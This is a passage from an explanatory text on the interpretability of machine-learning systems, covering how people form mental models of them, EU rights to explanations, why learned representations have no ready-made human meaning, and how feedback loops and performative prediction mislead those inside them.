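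The staff's beliefs about what the system sensed became more accurate, but only because they dropped wrong guesses. They named about two correct sensors both at the beginning and at the end. Their reasons for ruling things out were not always good. One person correctly decided that there were no cameras because cameras would be "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the screen hadn't changed after she talked in her manager's office.

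Their ideas of how the system turned these signals into a colour hardly changed. Two people thought it followed a list of yes-or-no rules. Two thought it recognised activities and ranked them by importance, and three thought it compared current activity with past levels, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand, and took the contributing features shown on the screen to be the manager's justification. When the screen was red but the manager was free, this person assumed the manager had finished the task and not yet pressed the key. Seeing the features made no clear difference to the group's beliefs, although a study of eight people could have detected only a very large effect.

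Most of these errors were probably harmless. Someone who thinks the system follows rules and someone who thinks it uses averages will both expect red when the manager is on the phone, and will act alike. Believing that the manager controls the display by hand is a more serious error, because staff would then read a red screen as a personal request not to be disturbed. The staff's biggest problem was that the system couldn't detect whether the manager was in the office, and sometimes showed an absent one as available. Anyone who knew this could avoid a wasted walk, whatever else they believed about the system.

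Facebook users have made a similar mistake about who is responsible for what they see. In 2015, Eslami and colleagues reported that more than half of the 40 users they studied didn't know that an algorithm chose the posts in their news feed. Participants often assumed that friends whose posts were missing had decided to hide those posts from them. This belief affected what they thought of their friends, whereas a wrong idea of the ranking formula would have mattered little to them.

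Some beliefs about chatbots can also do more harm than others. A person might think that a chatbot looks up every answer in a database. This is partly true of chatbots that search the web, and it hardly matters to someone who wants ideas for dinner, but someone who believes it and asks for court cases to cite has no reason to suspect that a case might not exist. The user mentioned at the start, who thought a coding agent couldn't read certain files, was wrong about what information the system received. That kind of mistake is especially serious because nobody can take back data once it has gone to an outside company. People also adjust their behaviour to suit their theories, which can change the system itself.

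### How well specialists understand their own systems

Tullio and colleagues, who built the door screens, didn't fully understand their own models either. Some features selected in training reflected small quirks in one manager's data and were hard to interpret, so the researchers showed the staff only features that were both important and interpretable. For two managers, predictions from those features alone were as accurate as the full model's. For another, they were right 86.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the full model. Much of that model's extra accuracy therefore came from features the researchers could not easily put into words.

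In *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) interviewed 12 data scientists at Siemens, with three to 36 years of industrial experience, about an imagined system that would build and maintain models with little human help. Some wanted to know how balanced the data was or how the system had processed it. Others wanted to know how it ranked the candidate models and whether test conditions differed from those in use. One wanted it to report patterns of failure, such as a score that dropped on one factory computer every Monday between 6 and 9 a.m. To explain such a pattern, a data scientist would probably need to know what happens in the factory on Monday mornings.

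The researchers recruited these people through their own contacts and asked about a tool that didn't exist, so the interviews can't show how well data scientists understand models they have built. They do show that people with long experience of machine learning still expect to need information about the particular model, the machines it runs on and the work it is for.

Experience also affects how people read a system's output. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Broniatowski (2021) applies a psychological theory that people remember information both in exact detail and as a gist, its simple meaning for the matter at hand. People usually prefer to decide from the gist, and experts in a field do so more than novices. Broniatowski uses "explanation" for an account of how a system produced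 its output and "interpretation" for what the output means to the user. When a car's engine light comes on, the explanation might be an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic.

In one of his examples, a model estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's sore throat is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation would list the symptoms and the weight the model gave each one. An interpretation would be that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may have unpleasant side effects, and add to antibiotic resistance. An experienced doctor might still prescribe them to an unusually vulnerable patient, relying on the gist that it is better to be safe than sorry.

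Another example is a table of invented scores for four models that detect malicious behaviour online. False accusations are the main worry, so a novice might choose the model with perfect precision, meaning that everything it flagged was malicious. An expert finds this too good to be true and suspects a fault. The expert also sees that a model with 26.7% accuracy on a two-way choice would be right 73.3% of the time if someone swapped its answers. But exact detail is still useful, because only a reader who did the arithmetic would notice that this model's figures contradict each other. If half the cases are malicious, as the example assumes, its listed precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 60%.

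Two people can also take different gists from the same number. If a sepsis alert is right 20% of the time, any given alert is probably false, but the patient still has four times the average risk. A nurse who remembers that the alert is probably false may ignore it, while one who remembers the raised risk will check on the patient. Because sepsis is so dangerous, the second gist is clearly the better one to act on, but a nurse needs some medical knowledge to see why.

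### What the law lets people demand

People affected by a system usually have less access to it than anyone else, and may depend on the law to find out how it was used. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human involvement and contest the result. The GDPR also entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it did.

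An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that, to check this explanation, she should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of other scores from the year surrounding her assessment.

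The CJEU held that she was entitled to an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard, and the company still had to explain the system even if it was complex. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. In Zednik's terms, this is closer to telling her what the system does than why, although he expected people in her position to need only the "why". If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

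This right is mainly meant to let people contest decisions, and a short, clear explanation serves that purpose well if it is true. But a customer who receives only a simple explanation can do little to check it, which is why the Viennese expert had asked for much more. The customer may have to rely on a court or regulator to check it.

US law gives borrowers a narrower right. As Broniatowski notes, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered.

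The GDPR right may not help the sepsis patient, because it applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. An earlier CJEU ruling, on the credit agency SCHUFA, extended the right to some cases where a person appears to make the decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The rule would probably not cover a doctor who examines the patient before acting on an alert, but the answer is less clear for a ward where staff follow every alert without question.

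Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems. Someone who considers that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in July 2026, postponed many of the Act's other rules but did not change that date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). According to the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which does not contain Article 86.

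The delay still weakens the right in practice. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. For the systems that Article 86 covers, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, an organisation could argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Some people will therefore have a right to an explanation without knowing that such a system was involved.

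Article 86 applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Software that watches patients already on a ward is more likely to count as a medical device. The Act treats many such devices as high-risk under a separate heading, and Reed Smith, another law firm, reports in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* that these devices have until 2 August 2028 to comply. But Article 86 does not cover that heading, so a patient would probably have no right under it to be told why the sepsis alert had not gone off.

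## Why learned representations have no ready-made human meaning

A company can owe someone an explanation and still be unable to give a good one. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or governments, the second is a lack of technical skill among the people who want to understand the system, and the third comes from machine learning itself. Training fits a large set of numbers to data all at once, and the result need not match the way people reason or the meanings they look for.

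Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, at least for people who can read what the company releases. Secrecy was the main obstacle for the Austrian customer who couldn't get a phone contract, and her court's expert could have learned a lot from the formula. Teaching people, or hiring someone already trained, solves a lack of skill. Neither disclosure nor expertise helps much with the mismatch between training and human interpretation, because a skilled engineer who can see every weight still faces it.

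### Two models with nothing hidden

Burrell illustrated the mismatch with two models small enough for her to inspect every number. One was a neural network that recognized handwritten digits. It had a layer of hidden units between the pixels and the answer, and each unit computed one intermediate number. A person designing such a layer might have one unit detect a horizontal bar and another a closed loop. The trained units didn't match any strokes a person would pick out, and they were different when she trained the network again.

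The hidden units of two networks trained to read digits differ because training has to start from random weights. If all the hidden units in a network started out equal, they would all receive the same corrections and stay equal. Random starting values let the units develop different roles, and those roles vary from one training run to the next. A description of the seventh unit in one network therefore could not be used for the seventh unit in the other, even if both networks read digits equally well.

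The spam filter was simpler, with one weight for each word, much like the small loan model. The largest weight was 0.50, for "our", while "Nigeria" had a weight of −0.002, which is practically neutral. People who remember scam emails from supposed Nigerian officials would have expected the reverse. The filter may still catch those emails. If they nearly always contain other suspicious words, the weights on those words can be enough to flag them, and "Nigeria" adds nothing more.

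This problem is milder than the one with the digit network, where a reader doesn't know what each number measures. Every weight in the filter belongs to an English word, so the reader knows exactly what it does and is surprised only by its size.

### Meaning for people and meaning for machines

The digit network lacks semantic grounding, which here means a reliable tie between a quantity inside a model and a meaning that people share and can check. The term resembles the name of a different, older philosophical problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself, and not only to the people who read them.

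Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner would go from one string of meaningless marks to the next without ever finding out what any of them stood for. Harnad thought someone could conceivably learn a second language this way, though with difficulty, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought no one could learn a first language this way, and he believed that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as a first-language learner.

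As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Harnad aimed this only at symbolic AI, programs that combine symbols under explicit rules based on the symbols' shapes. He didn't count neural networks as symbol systems, because their patterns of connections don't combine under a formal grammar that someone could interpret systematically. He hoped networks would be part of the solution, since a network might learn which features of an image reliably separate a horse from a mule or donkey, and so connect the symbol "horse" to horses.

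A system can have either kind of grounding without the other. In the loan manager's hand-written rule, the variable for debt has excellent semantic grounding because the bank can check it against the applicant's records, but on Harnad's view it means nothing to the program. A network of the kind Harnad hoped for might pick out horses perfectly using features that nobody can name. Even if that solved his problem, the people overseeing the network still wouldn't know what its features meant. The discussion below concerns only the overseers' problem and doesn't depend on whether machines understand anything.

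### Why training doesn't supply meanings

The argument that learned representations have no ready-made human meaning has three premises:

1. Training changes the weights only in order to lower the loss.
2. Many different representations give the same loss, or very nearly the same.
3. Nothing in an ordinary loss favours representations that match human concepts.

If all three are true, lowering the loss doesn't guarantee that learned representations will match human concepts. They can still match, for instance because of something in the data, but nobody can assume they do without checking.

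Training can also favour simple representations. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, and OpenAI's experiment with mostly-zero weights shows that they can also force a network to use few connections. The resulting representations may be easier to study, but they don't necessarily have a human meaning.

People know what a model's inputs and output stand for. The loan model, for example, receives incomes and debts, and training compares its output with whether the borrower repaid. But even when people have labelled every training example by hand, the loss compares their labels only with the output, so the stages in between can contain anything that leads to the right output.

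Research directly supports the premise that many different representations can do the same job. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) expect models to become more alike, but accept that two models can give the same output on all their training data and still have distinct representations. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which models kept behaving alike even though their internals didn't line up.

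### The same output from different numbers

Two in-between numbers are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose that in some loan model h1 measures how heavy an applicant's debts are, h2 measures how settled they are at their address, and the output, a risk score, is simply twice h1. Now turn the two axes by 45 degrees, as one might turn a sheet of graph paper under a set of points, and call the new coordinates a and b:

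```
original:   output = 2·h1 + 0·h2

rotated:    a = (h1 + h2) / √2
            b = (h2 − h1) / √2
            output = √2·a − √2·b
                   = (h1 + h2) − (h2 − h1)
                   = 2·h1
```

The rotated model gives every applicant the same score as the original, so it has exactly the same loss, and the loss gives training no reason to prefer one to the other. But neither a nor b means what h1 meant. Here are two applicants with equally heavy debts:

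| Applicant | h1 | h2 | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long at their address | 3 | 5 | 5.66 | 1.41 | 6 |
| Recently moved | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | −1.41 | 6 |

The rotated model gives both applicants the same score, even though a is twice as large for one as for the other. An engineer who saw only this model might well conclude from a that it treats them very differently. The quantity a is a blend of debt and stability that loan officers have no word for, and rotating by any angle other than 45 degrees would have produced a different blend.

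The information about debt is still there, and anyone can recover h1 by computing (a − b)/√2. But to know that this is the right combination, they must think of looking for debt and have a set of applicants whose debts they have measured separately. The rotation also preserves the distances between applicants. These two are 4 apart in both the original and the rotated coordinates, which matters a great deal for the claim that models are converging.

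Arbitrary rotations no longer preserve the function when a model uses ReLUs ("rectified linear units"), which set negative in-between numbers to zero, as in the larger loan model described earlier. For an applicant with h1 = 3 and h2 = −5, the original model turns these numbers into 3 and 0, and the output is 6. In the rotated model, a is −1.41 and b is −5.66, so both become zero, and so does the output.

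With ReLUs, an engineer can still reorder the units, or double a unit's value and halve the weight on it, without changing the output. These changes don't affect what each unit responds to, so individual units have a special status that they lack in the two-number example. That status doesn't give them human meanings. Burrell's digit reader presumably applied a function of this kind to each unit, as practically all networks do, and its units still changed between runs. In the networks behind chatbots, the stages also pass each other a long list of numbers through plain multiplication and addition. An engineer could rotate that list almost freely without changing the output, as long as the weights on either side changed to match.

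### Several concepts in one unit

A network may also use one unit for several concepts, an arrangement known as superposition. It pays off when the data contain more useful features than the network has units, and when few of those features turn up together. Suppose a network has two units for keeping track of three email topics, each of them rare. It can give each topic its own pattern across the two units:

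| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Football | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Medicine | −0.50 | −0.87 |

To read off a topic, the next stage multiplies the two unit values by that topic's row, adds the results and sets a negative sum to zero. An email about football puts the units at −0.50 and 0.87. Football then scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, while invoices and medicine each get −0.5, which is set to zero. The network has stored three topics in two units without error.

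This arrangement makes a mistake on an email about football invoices. The two patterns add up to 0.50 and 0.87, so each topic scores only 0.5. If such emails are rare enough, this mistake adds less to the loss than dropping one of the topics would. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks learn arrangements like this triangle when they have fewer units than their data has features.

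Unit 2 is hard to interpret because it goes up for football, goes down for medicine, and stays at zero both for invoices and for emails about none of the three topics. Unit 1 responds to all three. Rotation doesn't cause the difficulty this time, and ReLUs don't remove it, because the arrangement depends on setting negative scores to zero.

According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026), Paul Humphreys, the philosopher whose view of opacity Zednik shares, calls this sort of situation "representational opacity" and describes the representations in deep networks as implicit and distributed. A representation is implicit if people need some inference or transformation to find out what it refers to, and distributed if its content is spread over many units. The representation of football in the example is implicit because a reader has to know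 the right multiplication to find it, and distributed because neither unit stands for it by itself.

In Ratti's example from psychiatry, psychiatrists can help choose the features a model takes from brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex. Other psychiatrists can then ask how their colleagues measured it and whether it is relevant to the illness. When a network instead builds its own features from the image, it is hard to tell how it arrived at them or whether they reflect anything psychiatrists consider relevant. Humphreys concludes that machine learning may push human scientists out of the centre of science. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic, because scientists keep control over other important parts of the work.

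### Patterns that people cannot see

The loss doesn't measure whether a network uses human concepts, and in some cases a network can lower it by using something else. The network in the story about tanks used the weather, and Ratti mentions networks that classify scans as cancerous from non-medical information left in the image by mistake. These features are shortcuts, which predict the right answer in the training data but have little to do with what the network is meant to detect. People could at least describe the weather once they thought of it.

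Other predictive patterns are invisible to people. Changing a few pixels in an image can make a network misclassify it while a person sees no difference. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that the network is responding to such patterns, which differed from the view many researchers had held for some years that this was a kind of malfunction. They imperceptibly altered photographs so that a network would assign each one to a wrong category, then relabelled each with that category. To a person, the collection looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. A new network trained on it classified unaltered photographs far better than chance.

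The model could only have learned this from the imperceptible changes, since everything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that are associated with dogs, cats or ships in ordinary photographs. The experiment is old and used fairly small image networks, but its conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the model. If data contain patterns that predict the answer but that people can't perceive, a model that uses them can reach a lower loss than one restricted to what people see.

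### Do models converge?

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) rejects what it calls "automatic convergence", the expectation that models' concepts will come to match people's without deliberate effort. Researchers who expect this accept that models and people have different concepts now, but they think the two share far more than they did a few years ago and that larger models and more data will remove the remaining differences.

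A related idea is that models are converging with each other. In the best-known version, Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are approaching one shared statistical model of reality, which they call "platonic" after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. If they are right, the premise that many different representations would work becomes less true as models grow.

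"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models to learn similar representations. Fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. If there is a best representation, a large model is more likely to get close to it than a small one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, apparently more so the bigger they are, which should keep a very large model from settling on a needlessly strange representation.

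They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. Under certain conditions, the best such model makes the similarity of two items equal to a quantity called pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

```
PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x and y together) / ( P(x) · P(y) ) ]
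```

Two things that occur together as often as chance predicts get a value of zero, and two that occur together four times as often get log 4, or about 1.39. Since pictures and descriptions match one to one in this world, two pictures occur together as often as their descriptions do. A model of pictures and a model of text will therefore learn the same similarities. The match is looser in the real world, and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech.

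Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours, the items to which a model gives the most similar representations. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Better language models scored higher, but the score reached only 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. They left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

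Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the size of models can inflate their similarity scores. On measures that compare the overall structure of two models, scores rise with the number of numbers a model uses for each item, even if the two models have nothing in common. Deeper models also get more chances at a high score, because they have more layers and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers.

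Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their images, then measuring the scores again. They counted only the part of the real score above the level that shuffled pairs rarely exceed. If that level is 0.3, for example, a real score of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 0.14. On one common measure of overall structure, the correlation between a model's language ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. On a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items they place close together, and found little evidence of convergence beyond that.

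Koepke and colleagues doubt that vision and language models agree closely even on which items are neighbours. The earlier tests used only 1,024 items, so two models may choose the same neighbour for a photograph of a car only because the collection contains nothing closer. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same car model. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the share of common neighbours for one image-text pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The share fell far less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. When the number of neighbours compared was instead set at 1% of the collection, the image-text score stayed stable as the collection grew, so the two kinds of model agree on broad categories.

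They also checked whether language models released since the original study were still becoming more like vision models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models scored higher without being any more like vision models. On two tests from the original study that are closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

The most recent of these papers partly supports Huh and colleagues' view. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the local and global measures used by Gröger's team differed in a second way. The local measure used only which items are neighbours, while the global ones also depended on numerical distances or similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that uses the order of the distances but not their values. It links the closest pair of items, then the next closest, and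 so on, skipping any link between items that are already connected, until all the items form a single tree. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After the correction for size, this score also rose with the models' capacity.

When the researchers also required the models to agree on the length of each link, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. This is partly because the length requirement was strict. On the setting they call moderate, a shared link whose length differs by 10% between the two models counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a full match. On the tolerant setting, it counts for 91%. The results are good evidence that models agree more about which items belong together than about exact distances, but two models can fail the stricter tests without being very different.

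The premise that many different representations can work needs qualifying for models trained on the same kind of data. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from several families agreed almost perfectly on how similar the items within a category are, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A second language model is therefore much less likely to be completely unfamiliar than Burrell's second digit network.

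### What convergence would leave open

All these measures compare relations between items, not what individual units stand for. Koepke and colleagues mention that rotating a representation doesn't change the result of one of the main measures, and the same is true of nearest neighbours and of Huh and colleagues' theorem. The two loan models above would count as perfectly converged because every distance between applicants is the same in both, yet only one has a number for debt. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) refers to earlier work suggesting that real models also differ in their absolute coordinates while their internal distances stay consistent.

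Huh and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found "Rosetta neurons", individual units that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models. Where such units exist, a description that fits one model has a fair chance of fitting another.

There is also no consensus on what the models are converging on, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar structure in several models isn't enough to settle what any of them represents, and raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an animal is in the same internal state when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night, does that state mean "horse", or "horse or cow in the dark"? The same question arises for a unit that responds both to tumours and to a mark that one hospital leaves on its scans. Ten networks trained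 on that hospital's scans might all contain such a unit, and their agreement would not be evidence that it means "tumour".

### Concepts learned from human language

A better objection, to my mind the strongest for chatbots, starts from the data.

Text written by people is full of human concepts, and a model predicting the next word of a loan officer's notes would do better if it represented something like "financially stretched". Training on such text may well favour human concepts, even though the formula for the loss does not.

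Colour is a good test because psychologists have measured how different any two colours look to people. Huh and colleagues reproduced a 2021 finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human perception does. Larger models came closer to the human arrangement. Since the models had only text to learn from, they must have picked up this arrangement from the way people write. However, the match is only between distances, and colour is an unusually simple domain that three numbers describe almost completely. The finding makes it likely that language models contain a good deal of human conceptual structure, but it doesn't show where in the model that structure is.

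Hewitt and colleagues warn against being too quick to recognise a human concept in a model. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was favourable or unfavourable, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has worked out, and that a familiar name makes those differences easy to forget. They would rather invent new words for such things. However, they assume, rather than try to prove, that people and machines have different concepts.

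Hewitt and colleagues' best examples come from games. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game whose 37th move surprised expert players. They suspect that the move followed a general pattern that people still haven't identified, and they expect the gap in understanding to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks. But they also describe a 2023 study in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from a machine, although the learners in this study were among the best players in the world.

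### People are opaque too

People recognise horses without knowing how they do it. A radiologist who spots a tumour can't report what happened in their visual cortex, and the reasons they give afterwards may be partly made up. We still consult radiologists, so it may seem unfair to demand a better explanation from a network.

This is a sound objection to demanding a name for every in-between number. Hospitals judge radiologists by their training, their record and the opinions of colleagues, and can judge a network by its results too. But radiologists have an advantage because they learned the word "tumour" from other people and use it as others do. A colleague can ask which part of the scan they mean, disagree about its outline, and order a biopsy to settle the matter. Some of these checks also work on the network's output, since a biopsy can show whether "tumour" was the right answer, but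 very few work on its in-between numbers.

People also see in roughly the same way, so they have a fair idea of what might mislead a colleague, such as a blurred scan or a very small growth. But they can't see the pixel changes that mislead a network. A hospital can make up for this with more testing, but the test results are reliable only while the network stays the same and new scans resemble the ones in the test.

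## How feedback loops mislead the people inside them

A hospital can judge a scan-reading network by testing it on past scans, because the choice of software barely affects how a tumour looks. Systems that set interest rates, choose songs or give advice are harder to test this way because people respond to their outputs, and those responses often become training data. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the people or data that later shape the system.

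Feedback can arise at three points. During training, changes to each weight affect later changes to the others. After release, the model's outputs affect the data used for later training. During use, the outputs can change how people judge things for themselves. Feedback during training is mostly a problem for developers, but the other two kinds can mislead anyone.

### Weights that depend on each other

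In the small loan model, the correction to each weight depends on the prediction error, and therefore on every current weight. Once either weight has changed, the next correction to both will be different. The effect shows up even with the two borrowers from the earlier example, if they arrive in the opposite order:

| Order of the two loans | Weight on income | Weight on debt |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid loan first | 0.06 | −0.26 |
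| Defaulted loan first | 0.19 | −0.11 |

In a model this small, the difference would fade, because after many small steps through thousands of loans the weights reach about the same values whatever order the loans come in. This isn't guaranteed in large networks.

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the same cycle in neural networks. They use "learning opacity" to mean that people don't understand how the weights develop during training, and they distinguish this from the opacity of the finished model. They attribute it to feedback between weights and to networks' sensitivity to their starting weights and their data. In a 2015 study they cite, a network trained successfully with starting weights drawn from one distribution but failed when a single setting of that distribution was changed. In a 2017 study, an imperceptible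 change to one training image reversed a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

Developers can't reliably predict how a choice of starting weights will turn out, even when they can see the code, the data and every weight, and they often have to guess and try again. Users are much less affected, because the weights of the model they use have usually stopped changing. A loan applicant would gain little from knowing how the weight on debt reached −0.9.

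Stein and Raidl suspect that some learning opacity is irreducible, because removing these sensitivities would change how networks learn. They argue largely by comparison with complex systems in nature. The comparison also gives some reason to hope that researchers can find coarse descriptions of training, much as ecologists can write equations for the numbers of predators and prey without following any single animal.

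### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Some invented numbers show where this can lead. Suppose that 10% of a group of similar applicants would default at the bank's standard rate. The bank charges more as the predicted risk rises, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real risk:

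```
real default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted default rate
```

The bank first trains its model on old loans made at the standard rate, and the model predicts that 10% of borrowers will default. When the bank sets interest rates based on that prediction, 15% default. It retrains the model on the new records, the model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The next round produces 18.75%. The figures keep rising toward 20%, where they level off because a prediction of 20% produces a default rate of 20%.

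Perdomo's team calls a model in this position performatively stable. If θ stands for a model's weights, and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use, a stable model θ* satisfies:

```
θ* = the θ that minimises  E[ loss(z; θ) ],  with z drawn from D(θ*)
```

E means the average over cases z. In words, no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model brought about.

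A loan officer who checks the records at this point will find that 20% of the group defaulted, as predicted. Half of these defaults are due to the interest rate, but the officer would naturally conclude that the model has correctly identified risky borrowers. In a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data never give anyone a reason to doubt the model.

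A stable model may not be the best one available, even by its own measure of error. In the loan example, the average squared error at the stable point is 0.16. A model that predicted no defaults at all would have an error of only 0.10, because everyone would pay the standard rate and 10% would default. But the bank would not keep that model after retraining, because a prediction of 10% would have a slightly lower error, 0.09, on the data the model produced. The bank would switch to 10%, and further retraining would bring its prediction back up to 20%.

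Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish two ways to reduce error. A company can learn, by fitting the data it has, or steer, by pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Steering would benefit the borrowers here, but a platform could also steer by narrowing its users' tastes.

Whether retraining settles down depends on how strongly people react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for a suitable loss, each round multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, provided this factor is below 1. Here ε measures how far the data move when the weights change, β measures how much that movement changes the slope of the loss, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. In the loan example the factor is 0.5, and the predictions are 10, 5, 2.5 and then 1.25 points short of 20%. If each point of predicted risk added more than a point of real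 risk, the predictions would keep climbing until some other limit stopped them.

Later work has found convergence in more settings. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, reports that repeated retraining can reach stable points with neural networks too, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for a broad class of methods that update as data arrive. But convergence doesn't show that a model is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods designed to find a stable point reach the model with the highest loss.

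Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because an influential forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate prediction is always achievable, however the predictions affect the data. He also showed that such predictions are often undesirable, as with the forecast of 20% defaults, which is accurate even though the borrowers would be better off without it.

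### What a decision can change

Interest rates act on the outcome, but a lender's decisions can feed back in other ways. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and distinguished five kinds of loop. All of them can occur in lending:

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | People who expect a refusal stop applying |
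| Individual | The people themselves | A loan improves someone's ability to repay later ones |
| Feature | The recorded information | Repaying a loan raises a credit score |
| Outcome | The result the model predicts | A high interest rate leads to a default |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid |

Mistakes are especially hard to notice in model loops. If a bank wrongly refuses loans to everyone in some group, it collects no records that could show the error, and its measured accuracy on approved loans may be excellent. Sampling loops can also hide mistakes. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it. The company's new data then come mostly from native speakers, so the system may get even worse for everyone else while the remaining customers are satisfied.

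An outcome loop can also make a useful system look useless. Suppose staff respond to the sepsis alert by treating patients early, and the treatment prevents sepsis in some of them. The hospital's records will then show patients who had the warning signs but never developed sepsis. A model retrained on those records would give the signs less weight, and a manager who counted those alerts as false alarms might cancel the contract.

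### A feed with nothing to discover

A recommender can develop a strong slant even if its user has no preference and never changes. For example, a music feed might start with a pool of two items, one jazz and one folk. It picks an item from the pool at random, and whenever the user clicks, it adds another item of the same kind to the pool. The user is equally likely to click on either kind.

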